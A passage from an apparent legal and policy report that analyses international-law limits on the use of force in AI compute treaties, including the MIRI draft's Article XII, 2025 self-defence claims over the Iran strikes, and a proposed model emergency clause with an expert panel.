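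In its *Letter dated 27 June 2025 from the Chargé d’affaires a.i* (2025), the United States invoked Article 51. It claimed to be defending Israel as well as itself, said it had exhausted peaceful measures, and described the strikes as part of an armed conflict already under way. If there was such a conflict, Israel did not need to show that a new attack was imminent. But Iran's last missile barrage had come eight months earlier, and under *Oil Platforms* a response must be necessary to deal with the attack it answers.

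The argument about a closing window matters more for AI. Under it, a threat is imminent when the chance to stop it is about to disappear, whenever the harm itself would arrive. This has some logic, because a state that waits for a nuclear missile to launch has probably waited too long. However, the window may close years before any attack, and the frightened state decides when it is closing. For AI, the argument could justify bombing a data centre during construction, because its owner could later copy a finished model to other sites.

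Iran replied in its *Letter dated 30 June 2025 from the Permanent Representative* (2025) that neither attacker had suffered an armed attack, that the nuclear threat was a pretext, and that the strikes came two days before a scheduled round of talks. Opinio Juris also considers both countries' strikes manifestly unlawful, and a statement on Völkerrechtsblog finds no legitimate self-defence justification. Iran was not a neutral commentator, however. It had claimed Article 51 for its own strikes on Israel in its *Letter dated 16 June 2025 from the Permanent Representative* (2025). It also stretched Resolution 487, which condemned one Israeli attack, into a condemnation of attacks on nuclear facilities generally.

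Both sides relied on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Israel cited a finding by the agency's board that Iran had broken its safeguards obligations, while Iran cited a report by the agency's director general, which it said confirmed there was no evidence of a weapons programme. Both claims could be true, since a state can hide nuclear material without building a bomb.

The strikes did not settle the conflict either. Israel reported 24 civilian deaths by 17 June, and Iran reported 935 by the end of the month. Iran also moved to suspend cooperation with inspectors, which could make its programme harder to monitor. The two countries exchanged further strikes in 2026, and both again claimed self-defence.

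### Article XII of the MIRI draft

Article XII of the draft by Scher and colleagues would let a party use force to stop the development of superintelligence. It cites Article 51 of the UN Charter and adds that self-defence "may require pre-emptive actions", without mentioning the Charter's condition of an armed attack. Training a model is not an armed attack, even if it could end in catastrophe by accident. The draft therefore relies on a much wider right of self-defence than the Charter grants.

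Under the draft, a party may act on "credible evidence" that a state or other actor is working towards superintelligence in breach of the agreement, or imminently intends to. Its "Protective Actions" may include cyber sabotage, seizure of chips and military attack, and must be necessary and proportionate. But the draft does not specify who decides whether the evidence is credible, so the acting party would judge first. Because the draft presumes that unauthorised training beyond the limits aims at superintelligence, a large server room could, on a literal reading, meet the condition for Protective Actions, and only the necessity and proportionality tests would then protect it.

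Under the draft, force "should be" a last resort, after measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council. The draft waives these steps in emergencies and "time-sensitive situations". Because a large data centre can exceed the cap in three hours, an attacker could describe almost any case as time-sensitive.

The parties must minimise harm to civilians "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements". This is weaker than the law of war, under which an attack is unlawful if the expected civilian harm would be excessive, whatever the mission requires. The difference would be important in an attack on data centres that also serve hospitals and banks.

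Other parts of the article protect better against abuse. The attacker may not use an action as a pretext for annexation or regime change. It must publish a statement that explains its purpose, names its targets, and commits it to stop under stated conditions. Other governments could then check its conduct against the statement, although the attacker may delay publication for security reasons. The action must end once the coalition certifies that the dangerous work has stopped, but an attacker with a council seat might be able to veto that certificate.

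The parties also promise not to retaliate against "measured" actions or treat them as aggression. If a rival bombed a government's data centre by mistake, that government would have to decide during the attack whether the strike was measured enough for the promise to apply. The Executive Council reviews every action, but only afterwards, and the United States or China could probably block a finding against itself. In the *If Anyone Builds It* version, a majority of the fifteen-member council could condemn an attack and would report it to all the parties.

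### States that never agreed

Article XII also applies to non-parties, but under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty creates no obligations for a state that has not consented to it. A non-party that trained a model above the cap would not have breached the treaty, and it would keep its right to defend itself if the parties attacked. The parties' agreement that such a strike is not aggression would not bind the non-party. Under Article 103 of the UN Charter, the parties' Charter duties would also prevail over Article XII.

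The If Anyone Builds It version extends the threat to former parties. A state that has withdrawn "remains subject to Protective Actions", and a withdrawing state acknowledges that cooperating with the chip removal will help avoid them. A government that left for an honest reason and kept some chips to protect itself could face attack. A state can consent to a foreign military operation on its territory, but lawyers dispute whether consent given in a treaty still counts once the government objects. It would be even harder to rely on that consent after the state had lawfully withdrawn from the treaty.

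The parties can act against a non-party in several ways without using force. Scher and colleagues would deny it AI chips, and suggest that the parties could also stop it from renting computing power or using AI models in their territory. The lawful route to using force is through the UN Security Council, whose authority does not depend on membership of the AI treaty. Even if the United States and China both wanted action, they would need nine of the Council's fifteen votes and no veto from Britain, France or Russia.

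### The argument for an open threat

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that similar agreements usually leave the threat of force implicit. They make it explicit because they think deterrence is essential to their agreement and works better when everyone understands it. They want the threat to deter governments that wrongly believe a recklessly built superintelligence would benefit them. A written clause can also limit the use of force in ways that an unspoken threat cannot.

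The talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* adds that a nuclear weapon gives its owner an advantage over its enemies, whereas a misaligned superintelligence would kill its builder too. A government that accepted this would need little deterring, but one that rejected it would see a strike on its data centre as an ordinary attack by a rival and would probably respond to it as one.

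The draft's precedents are mostly evidence that powerful states sometimes use force, and weaker evidence of whether they are allowed to. They include Stuxnet, a cyberweapon that destroyed Iranian centrifuges, the 1998 bombing of Iraq, and the June 2025 strikes on Iran. There are also precedents for restraint. The United States had the only nuclear weapons until 1949, but it did not attack the Soviet Union to stop it from getting them.

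An open licence could also make attacks more likely. A leading state could use it to destroy a competitor's commercial data centres and keep its evidence secret. A state that expected to be a target would have reason to hide or disperse its chips, or to strike first. Even honest governments make mistakes. In 2003 the United States and Britain invaded Iraq over weapons that inspectors never found. Scher and colleagues are right that leaving the clause out would not remove these dangers, since states can attack without one. But Article XII promises the attacker that the other parties will not retaliate, which makes an attack on weak evidence less risky.

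### Sabotage and shared off-switches

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a form of deterrence without such a licence in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction and expect it to emerge without a treaty. If a state sought dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, first with covert action or cyberattacks and then, if these failed, with strikes on data centres. The expectation of sabotage would deter each state from seeking dominance.

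The early steps cause less harm than bombing and may be reversible. But each government would decide alone when a rival had gone too far, which is the problem that *Oil Platforms* addresses. The threat also works only while projects are easy to find and damage, so it would weaken if training were spread over many sites or if better algorithms needed fewer chips. Sabotage that destroys equipment may count as force, so acting covertly does not avoid the legal question.

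A shared off-switch would rest on consent. The MIRI draft allows inspectors to use chips that the Executive Council can disable remotely if it cannot verify compliance. But an accused council member could veto that order and keep its own chips running. A more demanding proposal would concentrate most frontier computing in remote, monitored sites and let a minority of members, perhaps 30 per cent, switch off a dangerous project, so that a few allies of the accused member could not protect it.

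With 20 members, six could order a shutdown. That would make it easier to order one because of a false alarm or for political ends, but members could restart the chips after a mistake, whereas they could not undo an air strike. The switches could not turn off a non-party's own chips, so the proposal keeps air strikes as a last resort and would still need rules on the use of force.

### Workable limits and their cost in time

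A treaty should say that its emergency clause excuses only the invoking state's own duties and never permits action on another state's territory. The treaty should also say that it neither widens nor narrows the right of self-defence under the UN Charter. These sentences would not delay a state's response in a crisis. They would leave the dispute over self-defence against imminent attacks unresolved, but a group of states cannot settle it for everyone else.

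Independent experts should also confirm the facts before anyone considers force. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 suspicious sites hide a banned training run. If intelligence agencies detect nine of them but wrongly accuse 5 per cent of the innocent sites, or about 50, only about 15 per cent of their accusations will be correct. If a separate inspection with the same error rates then confirms an accusation, the chance that it is correct rises to about 77 per cent, which is still poor grounds for a bombing. The gain would be smaller if the inspectors relied on the same faulty intelligence.

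The experts should answer the precise question on which the treaty's response depends, such as whether a site is running a training job above a stated size. The two sides' use of nuclear findings in 2025 shows the danger of findings that answer a different question. If inspectors needed 24 hours to get in and another 48 to report, a data centre with 100,000 H100-equivalents could perform about 26 times the capped computation in those three days. A run a thousand times the cap would need four months, so three days is only about 2.5 per cent of it. The delay is much more serious if a dangerous model needs far less computation, and Scher and colleagues admit that nobody knows how much it would need.

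Non-military measures differ greatly in speed. Members could activate an off-switch within minutes once they had agreed to use it, and could stop new chip deliveries within days. Sanctions may take months to have an effect, and a state that already has its chips could finish its training run before then. The treaty should therefore require governments to try the fastest peaceful measure likely to work, rather than every measure in turn.

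If those steps failed, the parties should take the experts' findings to the Security Council. A vote could take days or weeks, and a veto could prevent any action. A government that truly believed a rival was about to create an uncontrollable superintelligence might refuse to wait. It would then have to prove that its use of force was justified under Article 51, with no assurance that other states would hold back. Some governments would find that too risky and might let a real danger grow. That possibility has to be weighed against the risk of a mistaken strike, such as one on a data centre that was running hospital software.

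## A bounded clause and how it performs in three disputes

A government has less reason to bomb a rival's data centre, or to break its own cap, if the treaty offers a lawful remedy that works within days. The model clause below is meant to provide one. The clause is original to this report, and its numbers are starting points for negotiation. It assumes a treaty with a cap of 10^24 FLOP, inspectors and a technical body, as in the MIRI draft.

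1. A party may claim relief if:
   - (a) an attack or disaster that it did not cause has disabled services on which lives depend;
   - (b) another party has trained a model with more than twice the capped computation, or has kept inspectors out of a site for more than 30 days in a year;
   - (c) a state outside the treaty has trained such a model, or has a working data centre that could perform 100 times the capped computation within eight weeks; or
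   - (d) an equally grave event has occurred that concerns the training or use of frontier AI and that this treaty does not regulate. An event that falls short of a threshold in (a) to (c) does not qualify.
2. The claimant submits its evidence with the claim and explains why no measure within the cap would be enough. It may show secret evidence to the panel alone.
3. On ground (a), the claimant may at once train one model with up to three times the capped computation, in a declared data centre. Inspectors attend the run and hold the model until the panel rules. On the other grounds, the panel may authorise runs no larger than the danger requires, and every complying party may use the same allowance. Relief ends after 30 days unless the panel renews it. The parties then take joint custody of the model.
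4. A panel of five experts, from a list that the parties agree on in advance, decides whether the ground exists. It rules within 24 hours on ground (a) and within 14 days on the others, and may send inspectors to any site. Nationals of the claimant and of any state it accuses may not sit, and no party has a veto. If the panel misses its deadline, relief ends.
5. A party may withdraw on twelve months' notice, stating its reasons. During that time it remains bound, adds no covered chips and admits inspectors more often. If it revokes its notice, a later withdrawal requires a new one.
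6. However a party leaves, it places a tenth of its covered chips in sealed storage within 30 days of giving notice and another tenth each month, except for chips that run essential services. This duty lapses if the panel has confirmed ground (b), (c) or (d).
7. Each year the technical body measures how much computation a fixed level of capability requires, and lowers the cap in proportion unless two-thirds of the parties object.
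8. The parties exclude the plea of necessity for duties under this treaty, unless the panel cannot sit for reasons that the claimant did not cause. They have foreseen better algorithms, competitors outside the treaty and shifts in their relative strength, and regulate them here. Nothing in this article permits action on another state's territory or alters the right of self-defence.

### Reasons for the terms

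The ground on outside states uses a multiple of the cap because the cap is so low. About 210 H100s could perform 10^24 FLOP in eight weeks, so if the threshold were the cap itself, a modest server room in almost any country would give the parties a ground for relief. Performing a hundred times as many FLOP in the same period would take about 21,000 H100s, a cluster large enough that Scher and colleagues would expect intelligence services to find it.

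The clause sets no deadline for bringing a claim, because a government may spend years trying to persuade a rival to comply. The panel could still count an unexplained delay against the claimant. The International Law Commission's *Draft Articles on the Law of Treaties* (1966) describes a precedent from a dispute between France and Switzerland over customs-free zones. The Permanent Court of International Justice accepted Switzerland's argument that France had waited unreasonably long after the changes it cited.

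Only an attack or disaster allows a run before review, because a government cannot easily fake the failure of its hospitals and patients may die within days. Most other dangers develop more slowly. Sharing the allowance among complying parties removes the head start that a government could otherwise gain through a pretext, though several large runs are riskier than one.

General international law has no equivalent to the panel. In 1963 some members of the International Law Commission wanted the International Court of Justice to settle disputes over exit if the parties could not agree on another method. Others thought this unrealistic, and the draft required only notice and an attempt at peaceful settlement. The Commission also pointed out that requiring the objecting state's consent is no less arbitrary than letting the claimant decide. The panel therefore excludes nationals of both sides.

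Any party may leave on twelve months' notice, and the listed grounds determine only whether it must seal its chips. A government whose claim had failed would probably leave anyway, so a lawful route with a year's warning seems better than an unenforceable ban. The drawback is that a government may also leave lawfully for a bad reason. Unlike the MIRI draft, the model clause lets a departing state keep its chips if the panel has confirmed that the state faces a real threat.

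The rule on revoked notices responds to North Korea's reliance in 2003 on a notice it had suspended ten years earlier. The International Law Commission considered whether free revocation would defeat the purpose of notice, which is to give the other parties time to adjust. It kept free revocation as the default but allowed treaties to set a different rule.

Annual revision deals with a more general weakness of treaties. Binder explains in *Change and the Law of Treaties* that treaties tend to "freeze" the law when they are adopted, whereas customary law follows practice. Under Article XIII of the MIRI draft, the technical body can test newly trained models to see whether the thresholds need revision. Article XIV adds a review conference every three years, but a council member can veto any change.

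Under the model clause, the cap falls automatically. If efficiency tripled each year, the cap would drop to about 3.3 × 10^23 FLOP after one year and to 10^22 FLOP after just over four years. Inspectors could hardly enforce the cap at that level, because a small undeclared cluster could reach it in about a week. If restrictions on research held the annual gain to a factor of 1.5, the cap would take more than eleven years to fall to 10^22 FLOP.

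### How far the clause replaces general law

Drafters can exclude necessity in one sentence, because Article 25 lets an obligation rule out the plea. The laws of war do this by implication, but a tribunal might not read the same exclusion into a compute cap, so an express exclusion is safer. It also stops a state that has lost before the panel from trying again under Article 25. The clause makes an exception for when the panel cannot sit, because a war or a network failure could otherwise leave a government with a real emergency and no lawful remedy.

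The exclusion covers only the plea of necessity. If a rival commits a material breach, the other parties can still respond under Article 60 of the Vienna Convention.

Article 62 has no similar provision for opting out. The International Law Commission grounded the rule on changed circumstances in equity and justice. Lawyers had once treated the rule as an implied term of each treaty, which the parties could remove, but the Commission rejected that theory as a fiction that invited abuse. A tribunal might therefore disregard a bare statement that Article 62 does not apply, although it might also respect the parties' choice. Making the conditions of Article 62 hard to meet is safer.

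The model clause names the changes that the parties foresaw and sets a response to each, so a government would struggle to call them unforeseen. Similar provisions in the Danube dams treaty weakened Hungary's claim, although *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros Project (Judgment)* notes that they worked only by mutual consent. Ali's argument that failed negotiations should revive Article 62 would be weaker against a cap that falls unless two-thirds of the parties object.

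The right to leave on notice probably does more to limit Article 62. The International Law Commission expected the rule to have little or no relevance to treaties that allow this, because a party that can leave can also press for better terms. A state might still invoke Article 62 to avoid the twelve-month wait or to keep its chips, so the duty to seal chips applies however a party leaves. The Commission accepted that a treaty's own conditions for termination or withdrawal prevail over the default rules.

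Finke's five-year term would also reduce the need for Article 62, but would not eliminate it. The Commission observed that the twentieth century had shown how fundamentally circumstances could change within ten or twenty years. AI could change as much in five. Article 62 would keep a small role under the model clause too, because no list can cover a change that nobody imagined.

### Three disputes

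The table compares how four treaties would handle three disputes. In the first, a country outside the treaty will soon be able to train models far above the cap. In the second, a party's power use suggests a secret training run but does not prove one. In the third, a newly elected government declares that a rival's lawful lead in AI is an emergency. The silent treaty has the cap and inspectors that the model clause relies on, but no rules on emergencies or exit.

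| Dispute | Silent treaty | MIRI draft | Finke's proposal | Model clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider nears the capped capability | Doubtful claim under Article 62, possibly years of argument | Exit after 12 months without chips; force against the outsider as a last resort | Exit after 4 months with chips | No relief until the data centre works; then supervised runs for all complying parties |
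| Power data suggest a secret run | Each government judges for itself | Clarification within 5 days; an accused council member can veto an inspection | Exit after 4 months if the accuser calls it an extraordinary event; no procedure for checking | No relief yet; inspectors visit, and a long refusal becomes a ground |
| New government objects to a lawful lead | Claim fails in law, but perhaps no court can say so | Exit after 12 months without chips | Exit after 4 months with chips, or refusal to extend after 5 years | Claim fails; exit after 12 months with most chips in storage |

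The dispute over an outsider could arise early. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States and China stopped, the next closest developer would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. Negotiators would probably foresee this, so a claim under a silent treaty would be weak.

Suppose the outsider is building a data centre for 25,000 H100-equivalents. With half of them running, it could perform about 60 times the capped computation in eight weeks, and the panel would refuse relief. With all of them running, it could perform about 120 times the cap, and the members could receive permission within 14 days to match it. Finke's proposal gives a threatened member more freedom, because the member could train without inspectors after four months. The model clause provides relief faster once the data centre works, and it keeps the member under inspection.

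However, matching the outsider could create the system the treaty is meant to prevent. A government that thinks nobody could control such a system would gain nothing from permission to build one. It would do better to cut off the outsider's supply of chips, and the model clause does not help with that.

In the second dispute, a party's declared data centre uses a third more electricity than its declared work should need. Scher and colleagues list power monitoring among the ways to find chips, but power use shows only that the machines are busy. They could be training a banned model or using an old one to answer questions from millions of users.

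Two provisions of the MIRI draft could help resolve this doubt. After the council orders a challenge inspection, officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it until the inspectors get in. The draft also protects whistleblowers by letting them report anonymously and making asylum available to their families. A technician's testimony could show what the machines were doing even if electricity records could not. The model clause would work better with these provisions and without the council's veto over inspections.

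Under the model clause, the accused party must admit inspectors, and if it has not done so after 30 days, the other parties have a ground for relief. That limit is too long, because a determined cheat with 100,000 H100-equivalents could perform more than 250 times the capped computation in that time. A three-day limit would leave less time to cheat, but a fire or a security scare that delayed inspectors might then give every other party a ground for relief. The panel can reduce the problem by treating an early, unexplained refusal as evidence that a banned run took place.

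The new government has the weakest claim of the three. Some members of the International Law Commission wanted to state expressly that a change of policy can never justify leaving a treaty. Others thought "never" went too far, and gave the example of an alliance that neither side could accept after a radical political realignment. The Commission considered the ordinary conditions strict enough to exclude abusive claims. A compute cap differs from an alliance because rivals sign it expecting to disagree.

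Such governments will still appear. Finke expects states to change their minds about AI's risks and benefits more quickly than about most subjects, and therefore to want a plausible way out. The model clause gives the new government a way out without requiring the other parties to accept its claim of emergency. A government that only wanted to show voters it was tough on its rival could revoke the notice and recover its chips. One that intended to race would probably refuse to seal its chips, which would give the other parties an early warning.

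### How often the panel would be wrong

Even if a panel is fairly accurate, most of the claims it grants could be pretexts. Suppose states bring 100 claims, 10 genuine and 90 pretexts. A panel that accepts 80 per cent of genuine claims and 20 per cent of pretexts grants 8 genuine claims and 18 pretexts, so 69 per cent of its grants are wrong. These inputs and the others in the table below are illustrative, because nobody knows how many claims under an AI treaty would be genuine.

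| Assumptions | Genuine claims granted | Pretexts granted | Share of grants that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original panel | 8 | 18 | 69% |
| A cost for claiming deters 60 pretexts | 8 | 6 | 43% |
| Better evidence cuts acceptance of pretexts to 5% | 8 | 4.5 | 36% |
| Both improvements | 8 | 1.5 | 16% |
| A cost deters 10 pretexts and 5 genuine claims | 4 | 16 | 80% |

A self-judging clause would do worse than the original panel, because it would in effect accept every claim and be wrong about 90 out of 100. But if 50 of the 100 claims were genuine, the original panel would grant 40 of those and 10 pretexts, so only 20 per cent of its grants would be wrong.

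The clause could burden a state that invokes it with extra inspections, publication of the evidence, or a temporary ban on new chips. These burdens help only if they deter a larger share of pretexts than of genuine claims. As the earlier model of such burdens showed, a government seeking a decisive lead may accept a heavier one than a government with failing hospitals, and the last row of the table shows the result. Better evidence is safer in this respect because it does not deter genuine claimants.

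Whether the panel is worth having depends on how much harm each kind of error does, not only on the share of wrong grants. Compared with refusing every claim, the original panel gives relief to 8 states with real emergencies and 18 that do not deserve it. If all errors of the same kind do equal harm, the panel is better as long as refusing a genuine claim does more than 2.25 times as much harm as granting a pretext (18 ÷ 8). This is plausible for a run at three times the cap with the model in custody, since patients may die if the claim is refused. For a run at a thousand times the cap, wrong grants could easily do more harm. Limiting the relief can therefore matter as much as improving the panel's accuracy.

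### Where the clause fails

The panel cannot stop a party that ignores it. Its ruling gives the others a lawful reason to respond, but they may not want to. In Gan's example, a government that resumes its own programme after detecting a breakout recovers strategic value worth 1.2 but loses 0.8 through extra cost and risk. Of that loss, 0.2 comes from the added danger of catastrophe, assuming the government values survival, apart from any strategic advantage, at 1. If it valued survival at more than 3, the loss would exceed the gain and it would do better to stay paused. A rival that knew this could defy the panel without fearing a response.

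Evidence may also arrive too late, however fast the panel works. Suppose the follower in Gan's model secretly resumes development 12 months into a pause, and monitors discover this ten months later. A ten-month delay would have been short enough at the start of the pause, but by month 12 the follower needs only 8.61 months to catch up, so it has already overtaken the leader when the claim reaches the panel. Detection could easily take ten months, since even at the start of the pause, the least monitoring that would deter a breakout in the example takes about 31 months on average to produce a finding.

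Gan's answer is a response standard that tightens as the pause continues. The 30-day limit on refusing inspectors could get shorter each year, and the treaty could fund as much extra monitoring as governments were willing to pay for.

Finally, an emergency may fall outside the list. Suppose a new virus is spreading quickly, and a government's scientists believe a model trained at five times the cap could design a vaccine months sooner. The hospitals are still working, so the government cannot rely on the ground for disabled services. It cannot use the residual ground either, because the virus has nothing to do with frontier AI. The clause also excludes necessity, so the government is worse off than under a silent treaty, where it could at least try to prove that the run was the only way to save lives.

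The government could ask the other parties to consent, and in a pandemic they might do so quickly. If a rival refused, the government would have to obey the cap or break it without a legal excuse. Drafters could add a ground for any grave threat to many lives, but governments would then bring more claims about dangers that have not yet done visible harm. The panel would find these claims harder to judge than a claim that a hospital has lost power.
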